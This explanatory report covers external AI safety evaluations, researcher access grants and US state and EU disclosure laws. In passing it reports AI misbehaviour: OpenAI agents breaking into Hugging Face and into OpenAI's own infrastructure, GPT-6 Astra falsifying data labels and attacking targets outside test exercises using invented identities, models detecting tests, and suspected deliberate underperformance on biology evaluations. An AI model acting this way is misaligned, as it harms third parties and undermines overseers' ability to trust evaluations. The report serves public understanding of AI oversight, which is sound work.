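# Public disclosure of external AI safety studies and researcher access grants

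## What are external safety studies and researcher access grants?

Companies that train AI models, called developers, test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and they let some outsiders test them too. An external safety study is any test, review or investigation of a model's safety by a person or organisation outside the developer. These external evaluators include nonprofits, university groups, consultancies and sometimes government institutes, and they may be paid or unpaid. The developer decides who may examine its model. It makes an access grant when it decides to give an external evaluator something for research that ordinary customers do not get, whether an unreleased model, internal documents, computing credits or cash.

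Most of the debate about these studies concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. US state laws define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them by performance instead, including any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. The leading models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private. Anyone with an account can query a closed model, but outsiders need the developer's consent for any further access.

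*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gave two reasons to involve outsiders. A developer may misstate what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years while they held data on the harm their products caused. Or it may not know everything its model does, because a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can behave in more ways than any one team can check. Outsiders can test the developer's claims and find things that nobody inside thought to look for.

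### Four kinds of outside work

In pre-release testing, a developer gives an evaluator access to a model it has not yet launched. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some test what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, while others test whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it. The developer gets the results while it can still add safeguards or postpone the launch. It often mentions these results in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

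An audit checks a developer's conduct against a stated rule or standard. The term is used loosely, and Brundage and colleagues try to define it more precisely. They use "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a model or the company behind it, and "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An auditor may do both, but always to give assurance that the developer's statements are accurate or that the developer meets a standard. An audit can therefore examine the company itself, including how it guards its weights, who signs off on a release, and what it does with models that only its own staff use.

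An audit therefore needs something definite to check, and at present there is little. By that standard, much of what people now call AI auditing is review or research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), wants outsiders to focus on investigation, which means forming hypotheses about risk and gathering evidence for or against them.

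An embedded evaluation is an external study by people who work inside the developer for weeks or months. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced such an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to the company's description in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to employees directly. Embedded evaluators can see how the company behaved while making a model, whereas pre-release testers see a nearly finished product.

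The most common kind of external study is independent research on a released model. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that external research takes place mainly after release. They distinguish second-party research, which the developer authorises and assists, from third-party research, which is fully independent of the developer. A scholar who uses an ordinary paid account to test a chatbot for bias needs no grant, but the developer can still suspend the account if the tests break its terms of service.

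Studies do not always fit one of these categories, and one evaluator may work in several. For March to November 2026 alone, METR lists pre-release tests of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, reviews of the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models, and two three-week exercises in which staff attacked the systems that each company uses to monitor its AI agents. Its best-known study of the year followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR sent three people to OpenAI to find out why the agents had behaved as they did. They spent six days on the premises in total, according to the opening of their report, which the research blog beSpacific (2026) reposted. That is short for an embedded evaluation, and the study was not an audit because its purpose was to understand what the agents had done.

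### What a grant contains, and what the developer asks in return

The smallest grant is a discount on ordinary query access. Thorough testing can take many queries, and Harrington and Vermeulen describe the cost as an unfair barrier. They say some developers lower it by subsidising use of their API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model.

Other grants give access to the model itself. An evaluator may get a version without safeguards, because it is hard to learn what a model can disclose about pathogens if it refuses every question about them. Anderljung and colleagues also list access to base models (before the training that turns them into assistants), families of related models, the separate components of a deployed system, and the ability to fine-tune, which means training the model further on data the evaluator chooses. Researchers can use training checkpoints,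 copies that the developer saves partway through training, to look for when a behaviour first appeared, which can be the central question after an incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether misbehaviour goes back to particular training runs, and says that a thorough investigation requires them to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

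Companies may also give researchers internal documents and records. When METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic piloted in 2025, it received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their raw reasoning, according to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that contributed one of the three investigators. Even generous grants exclude some material. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, it withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models.

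A grant from an AI developer can include money, but free or subsidized access can also be worth a good deal to an evaluator that takes no payment. Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* reported that in 2024 Anthropic offered to pay third parties to build new tests of advanced abilities. In a far larger arrangement in 2026, Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power involved. NPR quotes METR acknowledging that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

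In return, the developer usually asks for confidentiality and a chance to read the draft, and some developers ask for more, up to a right to approve publication. The METR team at Anthropic works under binding agreements and in isolation from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Brundage and colleagues describe a field of one-off contracts that the public seldom sees and that let developers influence a study's timing, scope and publication.

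### From grant to publication

Published external studies can still omit information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR published it on 5 November and said what it had to leave out.

A developer must grant access before a study can begin, so a refusal means there is no study to disclose. A university researcher might apply to a developer's access programme, while a body like METR negotiates. NDTV, drawing on Reuters, reported that in negotiations with METR and others, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open. Harrington and Vermeulen worry that a developer could also limit research less visibly, by continuing to grant access but favouring research that suits its own priorities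 or threatens its business less.

The two sides then settle the scope. METR's question at Anthropic was about the pace of research, so the answer would not establish whether, for example, the company's biological safeguards work. The scope of the Hugging Face investigation excluded both earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Time also limits scope. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, five business days to examine its Astra model before release. According to NPR, SecureBio cut back its plans and then received four days. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

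Findings can also go unpublished because they are unclear, dull or unwelcome, even if nobody has forbidden their release. Much of what METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. METR published its conclusions anyway and stated the uncertainty, but another evaluator with similar evidence might have published nothing.

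Next, the developer reads the draft. This is useful because outsiders make factual mistakes and may publish secrets without recognising them. The developer's power over the report depends on the contract. Anthropic can block reports by evaluators on its lowest tier of access, which now includes SecureBio, because they need approval to publish. It cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices.

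Anthropic could redact passages of METR's text before publication. It left in the broadest conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings relied on the missing material, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it could require only narrowly defined redactions from METR, but the right METR describes in the assessment covered any non-public information in the post.

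The summary comes last, and most readers read only that. It may be a plain-language summary for people without technical training or a few lines in a system card. System cards often give evaluators' results with little detail about how they reached them, and a few lines are too short to include a table of missing evidence like METR's. Some evaluators post their full reports on their own websites, so a determined reader can at least check them.

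### Public and confidential disclosure

Developers usually share the passages they redact with someone. Anthropic chose METR to review part of its February 2026 risk report and gave it, in confidence, a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Public disclosure lets anyone read and use the information. Confidential disclosure gives it to a named recipient who has a duty to keep it secret. An auditor or evaluator normally holds the information under a contract with the developer and can do little with it beyond writing a conclusion, whereas a regulator holds it under public authority and may be able to order changes. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full audit reports to a company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

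Developers tend to favour the confidential route. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the information and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Clubic reports that Anthropic compares this to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The difference is serious, because bank examiners answer to the state, while METR's staff are inside Anthropic at the company's own invitation.

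A trustworthy conclusion may be enough for some audiences, such as an insurer or a corporate customer that wants to know whether a model's safeguards work and has no particular need to see the test data. Anderljung and colleagues argue for a wider public audience. If information were published rather than staying in a regulator's files, users could choose better between systems and put pressure on developers, civil society groups could argue for specific protections, and legislators could write better law.

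Outside scientists want the evidence itself, but people disagree about how much the public should have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues think transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. They propose a qualified auditor with deep access. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable but wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Rival developers could then copy safety methods that work, which is hard to do through private channels. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster AI than the companies' employees do, could join the argument over standards, and anyone could judge whether the evaluator had done a good job. On this view, readers should only have to trust that an evaluator is not lying about what it saw. Readers of METR's assessment of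 Anthropic also had to trust METR's judgment, because most of the assessment's best evidence had been removed.

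## What must developers publish about outside studies by law?

METR could publish its findings about Anthropic because its agreement with the company allowed it to, and the law played little part. California requires large developers to summarise how far outsiders took part in their risk assessments, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but neither state requires developers to publish what the outsiders wrote. Illinois will go further from 2028, when its law will require large developers to hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. None of the three states requires developers to list the people to whom they have given access, credits or money.

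### California and New York: a summary at release

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required any company that trains a frontier model to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller company's report need only give the company's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses.

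Only a "large frontier developer" has duties concerning outside studies. This is a company that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Its report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its frontier AI framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish this framework, which explains how they manage catastrophic risk, comply with it, and review it every year. They must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

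The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and to check whether its safeguards work. So a reader should be able to look up the general role a company gives outsiders, then see at each release how far they took part. But SB 53 does not require developers to use outsiders. A developer that seldom invites them could describe that as its approach and report at each release that no third party was involved.

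How much developers must disclose depends largely on the word "extent", which the California Legislature left undefined. A full answer would name the evaluators and state how long they had, which version of the model they tested and any restrictions on what they could publish. A much less detailed answer, such as a sentence reporting that two outside organisations tested the model for biological risk, might also comply. It is unclear whether SB 53 entitles readers to details such as the shortened time SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model, which they would want to know when deciding how much weight to give the results.

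The developer also writes the summary. SB 53 gives the evaluator no right to see it in advance or correct it, and the developer need not link to the evaluator's own report. Developers may put the required information in a larger document such as a system card, so the few lines on outside testing that many system cards already include may be enough. A developer must summarise only the results of assessments made under its own framework, so it has no duty to mention a serious flaw found by a university team with an ordinary account.

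The subject matter is narrow too. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes "expert-level assistance" as a relatively high standard. The definition excludes outside studies of racial bias, privacy or a chatbot's effect on suicidal users, however serious their findings.

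The timing of reports excludes more outside studies, because a report is due when a developer deploys a model, and use by its own staff alone does not count as deployment. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but those summaries are confidential. Much of the most in-depth outside work of 2026 concerned what happens inside companies, including METR's assessment of Anthropic's research and its Hugging Face investigation, and SB 53 did not require anyone to publish those studies. Developers also have some say over when an update to a released model requires a new report, because each framework sets out how the company decides whether a modification is substantial.

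New York's law is close to a copy of California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators pass amendments bringing it nearer to California's. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical, which is very nearly right. The codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* repeats California's four summaries almost word for word, including the undefined "extent". However, it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, a phrase that SB 53 does not include.

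The more important difference is that New York can add to its list without passing another law. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act gives examples, which are information after a safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frameworks to the office, but it doesn't limit the office to these. The office could plausibly ask developers to name their evaluators and state the terms of access, though nobody has yet tested how far its power goes.

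Both states considered compulsory audits and dropped them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the New York bill as introduced would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors and submit annual reports to the attorney general. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of California's bill would have required annual audits from 2030, with the auditor sending a high-level summary to the state attorney general within 30 days of finishing. At one stage the bill also exempted those summaries from the state's public records law, so the public would have learned little from them.

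### Illinois: an annual audit that the public can read

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk, and requires the same transparency report with the same four summaries. It adds an audit, and the developer must publish the results.

The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). The Senate adopted four floor amendments before its vote, and LegiScan lists none from the House. The duties in the engrossed bill, the version the Senate sent to the House, match those in the enacted law. Both versions also contain the same error, a reference to employee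 reports "made under Section 30" when the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

Each year, a large frontier developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, redactions and truthful statements. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor does not have to test a model or decide whether it is safe.

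The public could still learn something about safety testing from the audit, because Section 10 also requires the developer to comply with its own framework. If a developer commits in its framework to having outsiders test every new model for biological risk before release, the auditor would have to check whether they did. But the developer writes the framework, and a vague commitment leaves the auditor little to check, so a company could pass every audit under SB 315 while committing to very little. The same problem led Cotra to argue that outsiders should investigate rather than audit.

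SB 315 also sets rules for choosing the auditor. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer may pay them, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic when both are putting money into their evaluation partnership, or whether free computing credits would disqualify a nonprofit.

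An auditor gets a legal right to information that evaluators currently have to negotiate for. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. But it may impose security measures, such as confidentiality, limits on copying and note-taking, or a requirement to read documents on its premises.

The Illinois General Assembly then specifies what the auditor's report must contain:

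- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry them out and given them enough authority;
- how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among the people who did the work, whom the report must list;
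- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

This covers far more than "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A reader could learn what kinds of evidence the auditor saw, how it reached its conclusions, what it criticized, and how the company justified itself.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post on its website a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". It must send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It must also keep an unredacted copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

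The 30-day limit starts when the developer receives the report, but the Act sets no date by which the auditor must deliver it. A developer could hire its first auditor in January 2028 and publish nothing until much later that year, or perhaps the next. Whether developers must publish every year will depend on how the state interprets the duty to retain an auditor "annually".

The Act also leaves unclear who should write the summary. It requires the developer to publish one, but the auditor's report need not include it. The abandoned California provision was better on this point because it made the auditor responsible for a summary that would fairly present the outcome "in all material respects". SB 315 sets no comparable standard for the summary, although its general ban on materially misleading statements would cover some distortions. A developer could lead with the finding of substantial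 compliance and mention the deviations in one line at the end. But SB 315 also requires the auditor's report to be published with the summary, so readers can compare the two where the redactions permit. The laws in California and New York do not make this comparison possible.

SB 315 makes one smaller improvement on the other two laws by requiring large developers to provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. Researchers could then use software to collect every large developer's statements about outside evaluators and compare them across models and years. The audit summary does not have to be machine-readable.

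The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan. The duty to have a framework begins a year later, but the transparency report has no separate start date. Read literally, the Act therefore requires large developers to summarise assessments made under a framework before it requires them to have one. This may not matter much in practice, since California already requires both documents.

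### California's list of auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed two further California bills, both about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, which would assess AI systems and models. An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish standards for these assessments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law gives that work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency.

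*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of SB 813's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, includes no duty to publish an assessment in its list of what the law does. The law takes effect in January 2027. The agency will set rules for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence, and convene working groups to help identify safety standards. McNerney describes the law as the first of its kind in the nation, which can only refer to the verification scheme, because Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier.

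The companion bill, AB 1405, requires the agency to open a public AI Auditor Registry on its website by 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. A check of a developer's compliance with SB 53 would probably qualify. An evaluator would not need to register to measure how well a model can hack.

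The registry will show each auditor's name, business contact details, registration number and certifications, and the California laws under which it conducts audits. It will also include a description of the auditor's services in up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure, from which the auditor may remove trade secrets. The registry will include a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. Companies could use the registry to compare auditors, and journalists could check the methods that an auditor claims to follow.

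The registry will not list audits or show which developers an auditor has examined, what the auditor found or how much it earned. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct through the site. The agency will keep those reports and share them with other state bodies where enforcement requires it, but it does not have to post them.

California's requirements for the contents of an audit report are better than Illinois's in one respect, because a registered auditor must describe the limits of its work, including anything in scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. METR gave readers something similar when it listed the important evidence that it could not discuss. But the California auditor owes this account only to the company it audited, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it. The two states' laws might work better together,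 because if a developer commissioned one audit to satisfy both, the statement of limitations would be part of a report that Illinois makes it publish.

Neither California law requires anyone to have an audit. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the legislation was a first step towards audit requirements, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If California introduces such requirements, it will already have a list of auditors, but it would have to decide separately whether audits must be published.

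### The European code and federal measures

The European Union relies on its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

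Most of the reporting under the code goes to a regulator rather than the public. A signatory prepares a detailed Model Report for the European Commission's AI Office and attaches or links to any available reports by external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If no outsider tested the model, the signatory must justify that to the AI Office. These reporting duties are stronger than California's. The code also provides for evaluators to keep control over the publication of their findings.

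The company must publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, and the company may leave out sensitive commercial information. It need not describe the external evaluators' role. Readers in California have a stronger right to that information, although the AI Office will usually know far more than California's officials do.

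In the United States, the White House Accord of September 2026 is not legally binding. Federal measures could still affect what Illinois makes public, because SB 315 lets a developer comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as a substitute. The substitute must have incident-reporting standards at least roughly as strict as the state's, aim to deal with catastrophic risk in much the same way, and require independent audits on substantially equivalent terms.

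A non-binding accord could hardly pass that test because it cannot require an audit. A federal statute such as the FRONTIER Act would qualify only if its text met every condition. Even then, the wording is unclear on whether developers must publish the results of "equivalent" audits. If they don't have to, a developer could move from the Illinois system to a federal one and stop publishing its audit reports. New York's substitution rule carries less risk of this because it covers only safety incident reporting.

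### Why access grants fall outside these laws

In all three states, a developer must publish a transparency report if it deploys a frontier model, which means letting outsiders use, modify or copy the model or combine it with other software. Giving a model to an outside tester would fit that definition, so each state makes an exception. Illinois's exception covers access given mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model", so a developer there can lend an unreleased model to an evaluator without having to publish a report.

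California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) have the same kind of exception. Both exclude access for the primary purpose of "developing or evaluating" the model, but neither mentions researching it. This makes no difference for a body like METR or SecureBio, because testing a model is evaluating it.

The missing word might matter for other research. A developer might, for example, lend an unreleased model to economists to study how it changes accountants' work. The economists would be using the model, which is hard to describe as developing or evaluating it. In Illinois, the developer could argue that the economists are researching the model. In California and New York, the loan looks more like a deployment, which would require the developer to publish a transparency report. The question seems unsettled, and a cautious developer could avoid it by waiting until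 the public release to lend the model.

Even if the stricter reading prevailed, the public would learn little about the grant. The developer would have to publish a transparency report early, but that report describes the model and the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. It does not have to name the economists, explain why the developer chose them or give the terms it imposed.

Other grants fit the definition even less. A discount on a model already on sale involves no new model. Funding a university laboratory, letting researchers interview staff or showing them internal documents does not make a model available to anyone. A refusal leaves nothing to report, so readers cannot use these laws to learn whether a company turns away its critics.

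The legislators had a sensible reason for the exception. If giving a tester access to a model counted as a deployment, a developer would have to publish its risk summaries before the tester had helped to produce them, and might respond by sharing fewer models with testers. The three states could have kept the exception and still required a short notice of each access grant later, perhaps when the model was released, but none did.

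In Illinois, a grant might be disclosed indirectly through an audit report. The report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit, so a researcher among them who had recently taken money or credits from the developer might have to declare it there. That would cover a few people at one audit firm a year. Whether other grants are made public still depends on the developer, the recipient and the agreement between them.

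| Instrument | Who it covers | What it makes public about outside studies | When | Does a grant alone trigger publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement | By deployment of a new or substantially modified model | No for evaluation or development; unclear for other research |
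| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California; a state office may consider adding requirements | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form, plus a summary of the annual audit and the redacted report | By deployment; within 30 days of receiving the audit report | No |
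| California SB 813, from January 2027 | Verification organisations and companies that choose to use them | No duty to publish assessments in the sponsor's description | No date | No |
| California AB 1405, registry by January 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Auditors' details and methods, but no audit reports | From 2029 | No |
| EU code of practice, with duties from August 2025 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | High-level summary of risk results and safeguards | Where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | No |
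| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nobody is legally bound | No legal duty | No date | No |

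## What do developers and evaluators publish by choice?

No US law requires a developer to name its external evaluators, report how long they worked or publish what they concluded before release. Developers choose what to disclose, and their choices differ widely. OpenAI's 2026 system cards have separate sections for several outside organisations, with results and caveats. In 2025 Google DeepMind acknowledged that outsiders had tested its Gemini models but did not name the testers.

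### Recent system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, is one of the fuller examples. It covers the work of five outside evaluators: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body; SecureBio; and two security companies, Irregular and Gray Swan.

Apollo had three days to test Astra, and for two of them it had fast access to a near-final version whose step-by-step reasoning it could read. In one test, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo also found that Astra reasoned about being tested in about 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo believed that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour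 were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning how far it pursues the aims its developer intended. OpenAI published that opinion alongside the results.

AISI's results were less favorable. It simulated hard hacking exercises in which someone appeared to have left the internet connected by accident, and tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included inventing identities to get malicious code accepted into a shared software project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. AISI could not tell how much of this behavior occurred because Astra suspected it was in a simulation. AISI also studied whether humans or software could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it did not complete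 its tests of Astra working as an agent and made no claim about how well Astra could be monitored overall.

OpenAI reports the conditions of the other studies less consistently. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in breaking into real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that no attack succeeded on a fully hardened target. The sections on Irregular and SecureBio do not give the length of either study, although the SecureBio section lists the versions of the model tested, including one trained not to refuse requests. OpenAI discloses in the card that Apollo was short of time, but not that SecureBio had only four days.

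OpenAI also keeps a dated log of changes to the card. Six days after the release, it added a warning that a model with no observed failures in its tests may still fail elsewhere, and two weeks after that it corrected some health scores. Without the log, someone who had read the first version could not easily notice either change.

Outside results are especially useful when they differ from the developer's. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own biology tests in November 2026 found little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, and SecureBio found some gains and some losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed. This is a guess, but he would have had little reason to make it if OpenAI had published its own scores without Sequitur's.

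Anthropic also names evaluators. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research. However, Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR also relied partly on Anthropic's reports of how the model had done on internal tasks.

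A short summary can easily omit such details. Anthropic's overview of the risks of Fable 5.1 gave METR's work one sentence, which described METR's findings as consistent with the company's own view that the risk from automated AI research was low. "Consistent" could mean that METR had strong evidence for that view, or just that it had seen nothing to contradict it. The overview in Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 mentions AISI's tests on a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) alongside five of the company's own hacking evaluations, but makes clear who ran which.

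Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists more than two dozen cards for Gemini models alone, including one for Gemini 4 Argon that the company updated in October 2026. The company also published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Samadi notes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that the company's case for that model's safety is spread across a model card, this report and a supplement on methods.

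Even with these documents, readers sometimes cannot find out who the testers were. A critic on Mowshowitz's blog complained that Google had not named the institutions that tested Gemini 3, and hoped they were reputable. The AI Agent Index, an MIT survey of AI agents, found that Google mentions "external raters" for the Gemini app without identifying them.

Meta seems to have become more open. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that by May 2026 Apollo had assessed a newer Meta model, Muse Spark, and found the highest rate of test awareness it had ever observed.

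xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) presents the company's assessment of malicious use and loss of control, as well as the model's abilities in weapons-related science, hacking and manipulation. On outsiders, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned external tests of the older Grok 4, but it did not name the testers.

### How two indices compare developers

The institute's AI Safety Index has an indicator on outside testing that covers eight companies. Its standard is the European code of practice, under which companies should normally bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them enough access, information, time and other resources. The institute used company documents and a survey it sent to the companies. For this indicator, it describes what each company does but does not give a score.

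| Developer and model | Named evaluators | Deepest access reported | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, Apollo | Early or pre-release versions | AISI's access began on 22 September 2025, a week before release |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, Apollo, SecureBio and AISI | A version trained without refusals, or a base model | Between two and three weeks at most |
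| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Queries with safety filters off | Between three and five weeks at most |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | A version trained without refusals, or a base model | More than five weeks at most |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state academy | A version trained without refusals, or a base model | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Outside testing not mentioned | Not given | Not given |

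xAI and Google DeepMind reported the longest access, but they were also the only two companies that reported outside tests without naming a tester. Their evaluators may well have done more thorough work than OpenAI's. But a journalist who doubts OpenAI's account of GPT-5 can call METR or read METR's own report, and nobody can do the same for Grok 4. Google's testers also handed their data and analyses to the company, whose own experts rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports.

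The index has other limits. Developers have since replaced every model in it, and much of the information comes from the companies' own survey answers. "Not mentioned" can mean either that a company used no outsiders or that it used them without disclosing it.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, last published in December 2025, scores developers more mechanically. Its researchers give a developer one point or none for each question on a fixed list. For every question, they publish the information the developer disclosed, the reason for the score and an example of an answer that would earn the point. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* applies this method to o3 and o4-mini, two models from April 2025. On the first 29 questions, which cover training data, the people who prepare it, computing power and energy, OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining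 how website owners can block it.

One of those questions is whether a third party that is financially independent of the developer has direct access to the data used to build the model. A developer earns the point by naming at least one such party, and may also earn it by justifying why narrow parts of the data must stay closed. OpenAI disclosed nothing on this question and scored zero.
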